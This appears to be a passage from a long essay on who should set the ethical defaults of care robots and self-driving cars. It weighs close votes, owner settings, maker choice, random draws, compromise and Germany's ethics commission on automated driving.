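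Somebody also has to choose the threshold and the default. If a bare majority can choose them, 51 members could pass their preferred law and then require 60 votes to repeal it. If the choice takes 60 votes, an evenly split parliament will probably never adopt the rule. A legislature could at least pick a default more deliberately than a manufacturer would, for example by letting the patient decide until 60 percent of members agree on something else. But that default would itself decide Emma's case, and a bare majority would most likely have passed it.

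### When most people oppose what the winner promised

So far, people have voted directly on the drink. In a general election, they choose between parties with positions on many questions, so the result can differ from what majorities want even when opinion is not close. The Ostrogorski paradox, named after the Russian political scientist Moisey Ostrogorski, shows how large the difference can be.

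Suppose two parties disagree on three questions about robots. Should a care robot bring a patient alcohol against medical advice? May it tell a relative when a patient refuses her medicine? May a self-driving car cross a solid line to let an ambulance pass? Party X answers yes to all three, and party Y answers no. The electorate consists of five equal groups, and each voter supports the party she agrees with on most of the questions. The table shows which party each group agrees with on each question.

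| Group (20 percent each) | Alcohol | Telling a relative | Ambulance | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | Y | Y | Y |
| B | Y | X | Y | Y |
| C | Y | Y | X | Y |
| D | X | X | X | X |
| E | X | X | X | X |
| **Support for X** | **60%** | **60%** | **60%** | **40%** |

Y wins the election by 60 to 40 and passes three laws, each opposed by 60 percent of voters. Nobody has cheated or misunderstood anything. Groups A, D and E support X's answer on alcohol, but group A votes for Y because it agrees with Y on the other two questions.

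The example depends on voters giving every question equal weight. If group A cared more about alcohol than about the other two put together, it would vote for X, and X would win by 60 to 40. The paradox shows that this kind of mismatch can happen, but not how often. Since robots will rarely decide anyone's vote, a mismatch could easily occur there.

The objection that law might only record the wishes of 51 percent somewhat understates the problem, because a law passed by a party with a comfortable majority may not have the support of even half the public. Separate votes on each question would avoid this, either in a referendum or in parliament with members free to ignore the party line. Each law would then at least have the support of most of those who voted on it.

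### Does the margin affect acceptance?

May's theorem doesn't address whether the losing side will accept a narrow result. Researchers have studied this as a question of perceived legitimacy, mostly with imaginary referendums. In a conjoint experiment in Norway, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2019) gave survey respondents descriptions of referendums on European Union membership and asked whether the government should follow the result. The descriptions varied independently in turnout, the size of the majority and which side won.

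Most people thought governments should generally follow such referendums. But according to Arnesen, the share who thought so ranged from virtually everyone to only a quarter, depending on the combination of features. One of those features was whether respondents liked the outcome, so the margin alone can't explain the whole range. People on the losing side were much less willing to treat the result as a mandate, whatever the turnout and majority. They also required a larger majority than the winners did before accepting it.

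That last finding matters most for Emma's case. The people who would want care robots to keep pouring are the ones who need to be persuaded to accept a new law, and this evidence suggests that a 51 percent majority is least likely to persuade them.

A later study, *Beyond the Ballot* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024), extended the experiment outside Norway, surveying people in seven European countries, again about membership of the European Union. Both the margin and the turnout affected whether respondents thought a referendum made the decision legitimate, partly because they feared false majorities, in which the winning side might not have won if more people had voted. Arnesen's *The Wiggle Room of Majority Rule*, which covers six countries and 17,956 respondents, is probably an earlier version of the same work, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

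Both accounts describe a bias towards the status quo, and in *The Wiggle Room of Majority Rule* people accepted an unwanted continuation more readily than an unwanted change. For a new machine, the status quo is often whatever the first maker sold. If care robots have poured drinks for five years, a law making them refuse will seem like a change, and 51 percent support may not be enough for people to accept it. If the robots have always refused, the same law would only keep things as they are. An early manufacturer could therefore influence which laws people later accept as legitimate.

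These results apply only partly to robots. Membership of the European Union affects a whole country's future and has divided people for decades, whereas most people will never argue about sherry and care robots. Respondents in the experiments also knew how the public had voted. When a parliament makes a law, citizens normally see only the margin among its members, which can be far wider than the margin among the public.

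### The Swiss vote on electronic identity

Switzerland's law on electronic identity, or e-ID, passed both houses of parliament by a large majority, according to Heise's *Switzerland*, but only narrowly won a referendum. The law isn't about robots, but it sets rules for a new technology, and people disagreed about how to weigh convenience against privacy. Opponents forced the referendum with 55,344 valid signatures, according to the Swiss government's *e-ID* (2025). The Swiss government's *e-ID law approved at the ballot box* (2025) gives the official result as 50.39 percent in favour and 49.61 percent against, on a turnout of 49.55 percent. About a quarter of eligible voters therefore voted for the law, and slightly fewer voted against it.

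In the Swiss e-ID vote, yes finished 21,270 votes ahead, so the result would have reversed if 10,636 people, about one in every 250 who voted, had switched sides. Rutz (2025), in *Switzerland to introduce e-ID*, reports that almost 64 percent of Swiss voters living abroad voted yes and that the national yes share would have been 50.14 percent without them, though her starting figure of 50.34 percent is slightly below the official one. According to Swissinfo's *Five lessons from Swiss voters’ acceptance of e-ID*, another question on the ballot, which promised lower taxes on homeowners, drew conservative rural voters to the polls, and they nearly defeated the e-ID.

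A stricter rule would have produced the opposite result. Changes to the Swiss constitution need a majority of voters and a majority of cantons, the country's member states. Le News' *Swiss voters back digital IDs and homeowner tax reform* (2025) reports that 7.5 of 23 cantons were in favour, counting each of the six half-cantons as a half. The e-ID law was an ordinary law, so it needed only a majority of voters. Under the stricter rule, a minority of voters would have left the country without a state e-ID, much as a failed bill would leave Emma's robot on its factory setting.

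The closeness of the vote also encouraged a challenge in court. Opponents asked the Federal Supreme Court to annul the vote, partly because Swisscom, the state-controlled telecommunications company, had given about 30,000 francs to a committee campaigning for the law. The court refused in April 2026. SRF's *E-ID-Abstimmung muss nicht wiederholt werden* explains that the court annuls a vote only if an irregularity could have changed the result. When the margin is narrow, a smaller irregularity could meet that condition.

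The legal challenge to the narrow E-ID vote also depended partly on a narrow majority. cash.ch's *Die Abstimmung zur E-ID wird nicht wiederholt* reports that the judges split three to two over whether the complaint about Swisscom had arrived in time. The two judges in the minority sharply criticised the donation but agreed that it was too small to justify annulling the vote, since the committee had a budget of more than a million francs.

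Straight after the Swiss government won the e-ID vote, Federal Councillor Beat Jans told officials to act on the opponents' main criticisms as far as possible, according to the government's *Strengthening acceptance of e-ID with additional measures* (2026). Only providers with legal permission will now be able to retrieve a user's social insurance number. Companies must list the data they want in a public register, and users will get a warning when a company asks for too much.

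A legislature could treat Emma's case similarly by passing the law that 51 percent want and then reducing its burden on the other 49 percent. It might make refusal the rule but let a patient and her doctor agree on an exception. The Swiss government made its concessions without another vote, so their fairness depends on how well officials understood the losing side.

The dispute over Switzerland's e-ID hasn't ended either. Biometric Update's *Swiss campaign seeks constitutional safeguards as digital identity rollout advances* describes a new initiative for a constitutional guarantee that the e-ID stays voluntary. Its organisers have until May 2028 to collect 100,000 signatures. The government has also postponed the e-ID, which will not arrive in 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss e-ID delayed to beef up security* (2026).

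The vote also reversed an earlier one. In 2021 voters had rejected an e-ID that private companies would have issued, whereas the 2025 law made the state the issuer. Voters may have changed their minds a little, but they were also voting on a different proposal, because parliament had rewritten the law to meet the objection that defeated the first version.

### San Francisco's police robots

San Francisco's elected Board of Supervisors reversed itself within a week on whether police could use remote-controlled robots to kill. The eleven-member board had to decide the question because a 2021 California law required police departments to get their local governing body's approval for certain equipment, including remote-controlled vehicles.

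On 29 November 2022, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3, on a first reading, to let police use robots for deadly force. Its *Ordinance No. 257-22* (2022) records the conditions that members had added. Police had to have tried other kinds of force or calming tactics, or concluded that these wouldn't work, and one of three senior officers had to authorise the use. In the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), released after the vote, the police chief thanked the mayor, the board and the people of San Francisco for their "overwhelming support". The public hadn't voted on the policy, and many of those who spoke up over the next few days were furious.

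On 6 December the board changed course. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2022) show that a first motion passed by 6 to 5, the smallest majority possible with every member voting. It only deleted the conditions from the week before. Read literally, it would have left the police with their original, looser wording, which may be why two opponents of armed robots voted against it. The members unanimously withdrew that vote. They then voted 8 to 3 to add the sentence "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option", and 11 to 0 to approve the amended ordinance. The Associated Press' *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022) called the ban unanimous, which fits the vote on the ordinance but not the 8 to 3 vote on the ban.

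Five supervisors voted with the majority both times, first to allow lethal robots and then to ban them. Each majority had 8 of the 11 votes, or 73 percent, so both decisions would have passed even under a two-thirds requirement. A wide margin evidently doesn't mean that legislators have made up their minds. Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022) attributed the switches to pressure from activists and quoted one of the five, Gordon Mar, as saying he had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities. Loud opposition is evidence of strong feeling, which votes don't measure, but it doesn't show what most residents wanted, because people with moderate views seldom demonstrate.

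The reversal was possible partly because the ordinance needed a second vote before it could become law. Opponents had a week between the votes to respond, and no robot used lethal force under the policy during that week. When a vote about a dangerous machine is close, a compulsory delay may be more useful than requiring a larger majority, because a delay gives neither side a permanent advantage. The board passed the final version, with the ban, by 10 to 1 on 13 December. It had also sent a separate copy of the robot policy back to a committee, and state law requires the board to review the ordinance every year and decide whether to renew it.

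## The alternatives to law: owner settings, the maker's choice, chance and compromise

The weaknesses of a close vote matter less if every other way of deciding is worse. Without a law, a robot's owner could choose a setting, or its maker could choose one answer for everybody. The robot could also pick at random, or follow a compromise that gives each side part of what it wants. Researchers have studied several of these options for dilemma crashes, unavoidable accidents in which a self-driving car can affect only who or what is harmed. Crashes endanger more strangers than Emma's drink does, so an option that fails for self-driving cars may still work in her kitchen.

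### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, propose giving a self-driving car's passenger a control with three settings. The car sacrifices its passengers to save other people on the altruistic setting and saves its passengers on the egoistic one. On the impartial setting, it counts every life equally, so it does whatever kills the fewest people. If the numbers are equal, as in the tunnel with one passenger and one child, the impartial car needs a further rule, such as a fixed preference for one side or a random choice. The knob has no effect when the passenger is safe either way and the car must hit either one pedestrian or several, because the car would hit the one on every setting.

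Their case is partly about legal responsibility. A driver who kills somebody to save her own life may be able to plead necessity, a defence for people who do harm to escape a serious danger they didn't create. A programmer who makes the same choice in advance is in no danger, so it is doubtful whether the defence would cover him. Contissa and colleagues think it could cover a passenger who sets the knob, since her own life is at stake, although she might still owe compensation and would probably pay more for insurance.

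Real crashes usually involve a risk of death rather than a certainty, so they also describe a knob that turns smoothly. The passenger gives her own life a weight x between 0 and 1, which leaves 1 − x for the other person. The car multiplies each person's weight by their probability of dying and takes the option with the lower result. Suppose x is 0.6, swerving has a 50 percent chance of killing the passenger, and driving on has a 90 percent chance of killing a pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and driving on scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70 percent, driving on would score 0.28, so the car would drive on. If the passenger weighted both lives equally, the car would swerve in both cases.

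At x = 0.95, the passenger values her life at 19 times the pedestrian's, so her car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare her a 10 percent risk of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal. Their proposal still relies on law to set the limits, because each legal system would decide how much selfishness to permit and the maker would be liable for a knob that allowed more.

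Owner settings can work when the public is evenly split, since each half gets the car it prefers. But they settle the disagreement only among passengers. A child who falls in the road is subject to a setting that a stranger chose, perhaps months ago, and she can't find out what it is. Emma's case is easier, because her drinking mainly affects her. It is still hard to decide whether the patient or the robot's owner should control the setting, which is the question that split the 2015 care robot poll.

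### The case for one mandatory setting

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that passengers would be better off if the state required the same setting in every car. They see personal settings as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if nobody had. In *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides on their paper, Pan (2022) gives an example with three people in two cars, where each person is equally likely to be in either car. The expected number of deaths in a dilemma is 1 if every car minimises harm and 1.5 if every car protects its own passengers.

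These figures follow if two people share one car and the third is alone, only one car's occupants can survive, and the two cars are equally likely to control the outcome. Cars that minimise harm always sacrifice the lone traveller. With selfish cars, one person dies half the time and two die the other half.

Now let one of the three, Johanna, choose her own setting. On the same assumptions, her chance of dying in such a crash is as follows:

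| | Others minimise harm | Others protect themselves |
|---|---|---|
| **Johanna minimises harm** | 33% | 67% |
| **Johanna protects herself** | 17% | 50% |

A car with two people in it saves them on either setting, so Johanna's choice matters only when she is alone in the car that controls the outcome, which happens one time in six. The selfish setting lowers her risk by about 17 percentage points whether the others are generous or not. If all three choose it for that reason, each faces a 50 percent risk, compared with 33 percent if all three choose the generous setting.

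Gogoll and Müller conclude that only the state can get people out of this trap, by requiring manufacturers to follow a common standard. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, quotes the rule they propose: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

A mandatory setting that minimises harm serves everybody's interest only as long as nobody knows which seat they will be in. Someone who always drives alone would die in all of these crashes under the mandatory setting, but in only half of them if all cars were selfish, and so has a reason to vote against it. A couple who always travel together would survive every crash under the mandatory setting, and so have a reason to vote for it. Minimising harm also gives no answer in the tunnel case, where one person dies either way, so the state would need a second rule for the case that divides people.

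The argument doesn't apply to Emma. One patient's whisky puts other patients at no extra risk, so they don't need a mandatory setting to protect them from one another's choices.

### A car that people praise and won't buy

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), which *Science* published the following year, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found signs of the temptation that Johanna faces. They ran six online surveys of American residents, recruited through Mechanical Turk and paid 25 cents each. Of 182 people in the first survey, 76 percent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second survey, only 23 percent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, which is closer to the tunnel case.

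Respondents were less willing to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers than to approve of one. When 259 people imagined riding with a relative or another companion, their median likelihood of buying a car that protected its passengers was 50 on a scale up to 100. The median was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them and a family member to minimise deaths. In another survey, people divided 100 points among several kinds of car. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten others received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have, but 33 as a car to buy themselves.

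The last two surveys were about law. Average support for legally requiring the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario, even when the sacrifice would save ten people. Among 393 respondents, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

These answers are awkward for Gogoll and Müller, because people caught in a prisoner's dilemma have good reason to want a rule that binds everyone. Perhaps the respondents didn't see the connection, or didn't trust the government. Or they may have thought that dying for strangers is admirable but that the state has no right to demand it. Their answers about human drivers fit this last explanation fairly well, since they judged the sacrifice about equally moral for a driver and for an algorithm but were even less willing to force it on the driver. If that was their reason, they objected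 to the law on principle, and showing them the table would not change their minds.

Bonnefon and colleagues worry that a law requiring self-sacrifice could cause more deaths than it prevents by putting people off safer cars. In an invented example, self-driving cars would prevent 900 deaths a year and the mandatory setting would prevent another five. Delaying the cars by one year would then lead to 900 deaths, as many as the setting would prevent in 180 years. But this concern assumes that people would act on what they said in a survey about a car they had never seen. The researchers caution that they measured opinions at the very start of a public debate and that those opinions may not last.

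Later research is mixed. *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas* (Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz, 2021) cites 2019 work by Frank and colleagues that also found much less support for saving the greater number when people's own safety was at stake. But participants in a representative German survey by Sebastian Krügel, a researcher at the Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt, were willing to accept some risk themselves for the benefit of other road users. They chose driving manoeuvres in interactive pictures of traffic, where the options carried risks instead of certain deaths. What people approve and what they would buy may therefore conflict less on real roads than in stories where somebody is sure to die.

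### The maker's choice

A maker can act faster than a parliament, and its engineers understand what the sensors can detect and how the software fails. In the June 2014 tunnel poll, this kind of expertise was the main reason people gave for wanting manufacturers to decide. Robohub's *My (autonomous) car, my safety* (2014) reports that it made up 63 percent of their reasons, and that the view that lawmakers should never be trusted made up another 13 percent.

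Jason Millar, the robot ethicist who devised the tunnel problem, argues in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014) that designers' technical knowledge and ability to program a car don't give them the authority to decide whether its passenger should die to save a child. He compares the passenger to a patient. Doctors know more about cancer than their patients do, but the patient decides whether to have chemotherapy, and a doctor who ignored her wishes would be treating her paternalistically. Millar thinks designers should likewise let drivers settle the most personal questions. He doesn't want cars to ask about everything, just as nurses don't seek consent for every small procedure.

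The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a patient who refuses chemotherapy risks her own life, while the passenger in the tunnel is also deciding about the child's life. It fits Emma much better, because she is an actual patient and a robot that refuses her on its maker's orders does roughly what Millar accuses designers of doing.

Makers also have to please their customers. Bracanović repeats an example in which two companies sell cars that are equally safe overall. Of every 100 people who still die in accidents with the first company's cars, 50 are passengers and 50 are pedestrians. With the second company's cars, 10 are passengers and 90 are pedestrians. Buyers would prefer the second company, and the first would have to copy it or lose sales. Pedestrians would then be subject to a choice they had no part in, even as customers.

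When the public is evenly split, rival makers could sell robots that behave differently. One respondent to the tunnel poll thought that people already make a moral choice when they pick one manufacturer's car over another's. Contissa and colleagues compare buying a car with a fixed setting to turning the knob once, though a real knob can be turned again when there is a child on board. But if only one or two makers remain, half the public may find nothing on sale that behaves as they want.

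### Leaving it to chance

In July 2014, Robohub asked its readers what a car should do if it must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Hitting the helmeted rider would probably do less harm, but it would punish him for being careful. In the results (*Autonomous car poll*, 2014), 2 percent of respondents chose to hit the helmeted rider and 10 percent chose the one without a helmet. Another 45 percent wanted the car to brake and do nothing else, and 3 percent wanted it to use a random number. The write-up counts both of these groups as favouring chance, for a total of 48 percent. A further 30 percent thought the car shouldn't be able to detect helmets at all.

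A car that only brakes will tend to hit whoever is straight ahead, whereas drawing lots gives each rider an equal chance of being hit. The two are equivalent only if riders with helmets are as likely as riders without them to be straight ahead.

Respondents' dislike of singling people out may have been stronger than their liking for lotteries. Asked whether a car could always choose to hit people who break traffic laws, 70 percent said no and 20 percent said yes. But when asked more generally how cars should handle unavoidable crashes, 52 percent favoured minimising overall harm by spreading it out, which would require a lot of information about everyone involved. The poll's respondents were self-selected, so the exact shares matter less than this change of mind.

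Bodenschatz and colleagues tested support for chance more carefully. In a German laboratory, students earned money at a tedious task. Some of them had to cancel either one person's pay or two people's, or let a computer choose between the two with equal odds. Of the 50 whose decisions had real effects, 48 percent cancelled one person's pay and 46 percent used the computer. When 52 others made the same choice hypothetically, 35 percent chose the computer, but the groups are too small to show that real money made the difference. The researchers told the people choosing that they would learn who lost the money, so nobody could use the computer to avoid finding out. In a separate group of 72 students, half rated the random choice as the most moral one.

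Bodenschatz and colleagues then gave Americans two hypothetical cases in an online survey. In the first, a car had to kill one pedestrian or two, and 31 percent of 389 respondents wanted it to choose at random. In the second, software had to send the only available specialist to one of two patients. One was 50 years old with a 75 percent chance of survival, and the other was 59 with an 85 percent chance. Here 51 percent of 372 respondents preferred a random choice, 32 percent would have let the younger patient die, and 17 percent would have let the older one die. People seem more willing to leave the choice to chance when neither option is plainly better, which is roughly the situation when the public is evenly split. But the second case was also set in a hospital during the pandemic, which may explain part of the difference.

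Chance treats the two sides of a tie equally, and the person who loses can't complain that somebody judged her life to be worth less. Bodenschatz and colleagues mention Pennsylvania hospitals that allotted a scarce Covid drug by lottery, and patients who missed out reportedly still supported the system. They also point out that a machine can make a random draw instantly and others can check its program afterwards, neither of which is true of a driver in the last second before a crash. But choosing at random causes more deaths on average when one option would kill more people than the other. A car that tosses a coin between killing one person and killing two causes 1.5 deaths on average, as many as the selfish cars in Pan's example.

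Deciding by chance also works badly for requests that people can repeat. If Emma's robot tossed a coin each time she asked for a drink, she would have an 87.5 percent chance of getting one within three requests. To prevent this, the robot would have to toss once for the whole evening, and she might reasonably wonder why a coin should decide how she spends it.

Bracanović wants cars to have no rule for choosing one life over another. He objects that selfish settings use other people as mere means to the passenger's survival, and that a mandatory setting lets the state use people as mere means too. He also thinks people would live in fear if they knew that any car might sacrifice them because they were outnumbered on a particular street. He accepts that the mandatory setting would probably save more lives, but he doesn't think this makes up for the moral damage.

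A car without a rule for emergencies still has to divide risk between road users, however. Krügel argues that self-driving cars do this even in ordinary traffic, and that braking doesn't remove the ethical question. A car overtaking a cyclist, for example, has to balance the room it leaves her against its distance from the oncoming lorry.

### Compromise and the missing middle

One respondent to the care robot poll suggested a compromise in which the robot refuses once or twice and then obeys. This would give Emma time to reconsider and leave her the final decision. But she would soon learn that the third request always works, and the refusals would become little more than a formality, so people who put her health first would gain almost nothing.

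A better compromise would divide something that both camps care about. The robot could pour a small glass, stop after the second, or wait half an hour before bringing a drink. Emma and her doctor could agree on the limit, as another respondent proposed. Neither camp would get its first choice, and those who believe a carer should never give alcohol to an alcoholic would still object to every glass. Most people in the middle could probably accept it, and the details don't affect anyone else's safety.

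The tunnel case allows no compromise within a single crash, because either the passenger or the child dies, and a car that steers halfway between them might kill both. The only way to give each camp something is to save passengers in some crashes and children in others, which is a lottery spread over many accidents and offers little comfort to the family of someone who dies in one of them.

Ordinary traffic allows compromise because risks come in degrees. The car overtaking the cyclist can move a little further out, which slightly raises its passengers' risk and lowers hers. The smooth version of the ethical knob works this way. Philosophers designed the tunnel case to exclude such options, so a legislature that starts from it may conclude that compromise is impossible, even though engineers could find one in most situations a car will meet.

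### Who people want to decide

In the June 2014 tunnel poll, passengers were the most popular choice, ahead of lawmakers and far ahead of makers. Of the reasons respondents gave for choosing passengers, 55 percent were that people should be free to make life-and-death decisions for themselves, 14 percent were distrust of the technology, 12 percent were that the passenger is most affected, and 10 percent were based on ownership. The claim that the passenger is most affected is hard to defend when a child is lying in front of the car.

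Respondents who chose lawmakers gave different reasons. In 30 percent of their responses, they said lawmakers would be fairer and more impartial than passengers or manufacturers. Another 27 percent cited democratic legitimacy, 27 percent wanted all cars to follow one set of rules, and 12 percent thought the question was a legal one or part of a lawmaker's job. An impartial committee of engineers could satisfy the first group, and an industry standard could satisfy those who wanted uniform rules. Only the 27 percent who cited democratic legitimacy relied on the legitimacy argument, and in so small a poll, that is about ten readers of a robotics site.

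Bonnefon and colleagues ran larger surveys and also found little support for government regulation. Even in the most favourable scenario, with the respondent riding alone and ten pedestrians to save, average support for regulation requiring the sacrifice was between 36 and 48 on a 100-point scale. But the question combined who should decide with one particular decision. Someone who thinks passengers should come first might have welcomed a law that protected them.

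Neither set of respondents represents a whole country. Krügel's survey does represent Germany, but it measured which manoeuvres people preferred, not whom they wanted to choose the rules. Mital, Gnisa and colleagues (2026) offer more recent but looser evidence in *Public Perspectives on Robot Intervention*. In a public space in Karlsruhe, Germany, they displayed four scenes about robots, and passers-by left 65 notes. The passers-by used the colour-coded notes too inconsistently for votes to be counted. Many who wrote about a child running into traffic wanted the robot to stop the child at once. Several who wrote about a hospital without enough resources for two patients rejected the idea of a robot choosing who gets treated first.

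The notes suggest that people's trust in a robot depends on how urgent and clear the situation is. They contain less about who should write its rules. A robot that waits for a doctor is also following an instruction that a hospital, a manufacturer or a parliament had to decide on.

### Laws that adopt an alternative

Parliament can write any of these methods into law. One of the three things a law could do about Emma's drink was name who decides, and it could do the same for cars by requiring makers to fit an ethical knob. It could also limit how far the knob turns. A maximum of x = 0.6 would stop a car from ever exposing a pedestrian to more than one and a half times the risk that it spares its passenger. The pedestrian's representatives would have had a vote on that limit, even though she wouldn't have a knob herself.

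If parliament prefers to leave the choice to makers, it can require them to publish their defaults before they sell anything. For equal cases, it could require the car to choose at random and keep a record that investigators can check. It might instead forbid cars to collect certain facts. The philosopher Patrick Lin warned, in remarks quoted alongside the motorcyclist poll, that a company whose car detected a motorcyclist's helmet but did not use that information might be liable for harm it could have avoided. A statute could remove that liability, which a manufacturer cannot do itself. For care robots, parliament could require a reminder of the doctor's advice and a short wait before the first drink.

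Bracanović doubts that voting can help, arguing that a referendum doesn't make a practice right and that a tight result is an especially poor way to break a moral tie. This is true, but the legitimacy argument is only that people who can't agree need a fair way to decide. His own proposal, that cars have no rule for choosing between lives, also requires a fair way to decide, because somebody would have to stop makers from installing such a rule and passengers from paying for it, including those who think a car should save as many people as it can.

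Two camps that disagree about the tunnel case might still agree on a limited owner setting or a random draw, since neither would lose outright. A law based on either compromise might also put off fewer buyers than one that ordered their cars to sacrifice them. Bonnefon and colleagues asked only about laws that require sacrifice, so their figures don't show how people would respond to a law that left them some choice.

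## Germany: from an ethics commission to a statute on unavoidable crashes

*The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) describes Germany's 2021 law as the first comprehensive national law on autonomous driving. The law includes rules for unavoidable crashes. For instance, a car may not spare a child because she is younger than the person it would hit instead. Most of these rules first appeared four years earlier as guidelines from a committee of experts, so we can compare the experts' advice with the law parliament passed.

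### Fourteen experts and a minister

Alexander Dobrindt, then the federal transport minister, appointed the ethics commission in July 2016. It began work that September and presented 20 guidelines in June 2017, as the business ethicist Christoph Lütge, one of its members, recounts in *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* (2017).

The report of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) lists fourteen members. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. The others included professors of law and philosophy, an auxiliary bishop, a retired federal prosecutor, and the heads of the German Automobile Club and the federation of consumer organisations. The two members from carmakers were a Daimler board member and the head of research at Volkswagen. The list includes no serving member of the Bundestag, the elected chamber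 of parliament.

The members met five times in full session, formed five working groups and took test drives. In January 2017 they heard outside experts, including a managing director of the car industry association. They mention no survey or public hearing in their account of the procedure.

Citizens had no equal say in this. The minister chose the commission's members, mostly for their expertise or the organisations they led. Their guidelines had no legal force, even though Guideline 9 calls some kinds of programming "strictly prohibited".

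The Ethics Commission seems to have accepted this limit on its role. It held that decisions about safety and freedom must be weighed on the basis of democracy and fundamental rights, and that machines which give people binding orders may be a matter for the legislature. One of its examples was a care robot, which may lay out a patient's medicine but would deprive her of the right to decide for herself if it forced her to take it. This agrees with the rule against restraining Annie, which Vanderelst and Willems drew from their survey.

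### People before property

Guideline 7 concerns hazards that nobody can avoid despite every technical precaution. As far as technically feasible, a car must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person.

Few people would object to that in an ordinary case, but the Ethics Commission had doubts about it as a general rule. If a car avoids a pedestrian by hitting a road tanker, the oil spill could hurt far more people than the original accident. A collision could also bring down a large city's power grid. The commission kept the rule anyway, because engineers could program it with existing technology and it would prevent the most harm in most accidents. It added that when no person is at risk, protecting highly developed animals should come before avoiding ordinary property damage.

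### Decisions made before the crash

Guideline 8 covers true dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another. It states that nobody can clearly standardise these decisions, or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question, because they depend on the actual situation and on how the people in it behave.

The Ethics Commission's reasoning comes partly from criminal law. In Germany, a driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully, but a court may still find that she isn't culpable. The court judges her afterwards, on her particular circumstances. A programmer has to decide beforehand and for every case at once, so the commission thought the court's leniency couldn't simply become an instruction to a car. Contissa and colleagues had a similar worry about whether a programmer could plead necessity.

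The commission also objected that deciding in advance takes away the driver's freedom. It imagined a car on a hillside road that comes upon several children playing. A human driver could go over the cliff or risk killing them. If a programmer has already chosen, the driver lives or dies by someone else's decision, even if it was morally correct. The commission saw a danger of severe paternalism if the state prescribed the programming.

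This objection applies to the legitimacy argument as well as to carmakers, because an equal vote doesn't return the choice to the driver. But it is weaker than it first appears, because the children also have an interest in what happens, and they have no more control over the driver's choice than over the programmer's. In a car without a driver, nobody on board can make the choice.

Leaving the dilemma out of the software doesn't remove it either. In the TUM interview *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, Lütge considered a child who appears in front of a car on a narrow road with a cliff on one side and a sharp drop on the other. He said that programmers cannot decide to sacrifice the driver, so the car should brake as hard as it can. But in his scenario the car can't brake in time, so his answer leaves the child to bear the risk.

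### Offsetting victims and reducing injuries

Guideline 9 contains four rules for unavoidable accidents:

- The car may not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- Offsetting is forbidden, which means that the car may not treat harm to one victim as made up for by the benefit to others.
- Software that aims in a general way at fewer injuries "may be justifiable".
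- People involved in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who aren't.

The ban on offsetting and the allowance for reducing injuries are hard to reconcile. A car that steers towards one person to spare three reduces the number of injuries, but it seems to do so by offsetting one victim against three.

The Ethics Commission tried to separate the two by considering the choice before anyone knows who the victims will be. A car might have to hit either a group of three people or one person alone. Someone equally likely to be any of the four has a 75 percent chance of being hit if cars always hit the group, and a 25 percent chance if they always hit the single person. Before she knows where she will be standing, she has good reason to want cars that spare the group. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people who can't be identified beforehand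 but lowers the risk for everyone.

However, the commission attached the condition that the programming must reduce every road user's risk equally, which is probably impossible in real traffic. Cyclists often ride alone, whereas people on a bus travel in groups. A rule that favours groups would lower the bus passengers' risk more than the cyclist's, and might raise the cyclist's. Gogoll and Müller's mandatory setting has the same problem with people who always drive alone.

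The commission nevertheless refused to conclude from this argument that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and it classified any killing or serious injury by an autonomous vehicle as wrong without exception. But it added that the case may be different if several lives are already in immediate danger and all that matters is to save as many as possible. It would then seem reasonable to choose the course that leads to the fewest deaths. The commission reached no full consensus on this question and recommended further study.

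So the permission to count lives depends on who was already in danger, which is hard to express in software. If a car is skidding towards three people on a crossing and could still steer onto the pavement, a pedestrian on the pavement is safe until the car turns. But if the skid might have carried the car onto the pavement anyway, it is much less clear whether she was safe.

Lütge gave a simpler account in the TUM interview. He said the members had debated the point at length and concluded that reducing the number of casualties is justifiable. He added that severity also counts, so a car shouldn't kill one person to avoid grazing several.

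### The judgment on hijacked aircraft

A court case about hijacked aircraft strongly influenced the commission's caution about numbers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed an Aviation Security Act, which came into force in January 2005. One clause allowed the armed forces to shoot down a passenger aircraft that hijackers were using as a weapon. On 15 February 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck the clause down.

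The court gave two grounds. The first was that the constitution didn't let the federal government use the armed forces in this way. The second was human dignity, which Article 1 declares inviolable. Shooting down the aircraft would kill innocent passengers to save people on the ground, and the state would then be using the passengers as mere instruments for the safety of others. The court also rejected the argument that the passengers were going to die shortly anyway.

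The Ethics Commission noted that lawyers and philosophers dispute this position, but it held that lawmakers should observe it. The difficulty was to explain how any programming that counts victims could be compatible with it. Lütge answered in the TUM interview that the aircraft holds real, identifiable people, whereas those who write general programming to reduce casualties don't know who the victims will be.

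This distinction is weaker than it looks, because the Aviation Security Act was also a general rule, and when parliament passed it nobody knew which passengers it might affect. Defending it in the same way, by arguing that anybody might be in the aircraft or in the stadium below, would not have saved it.

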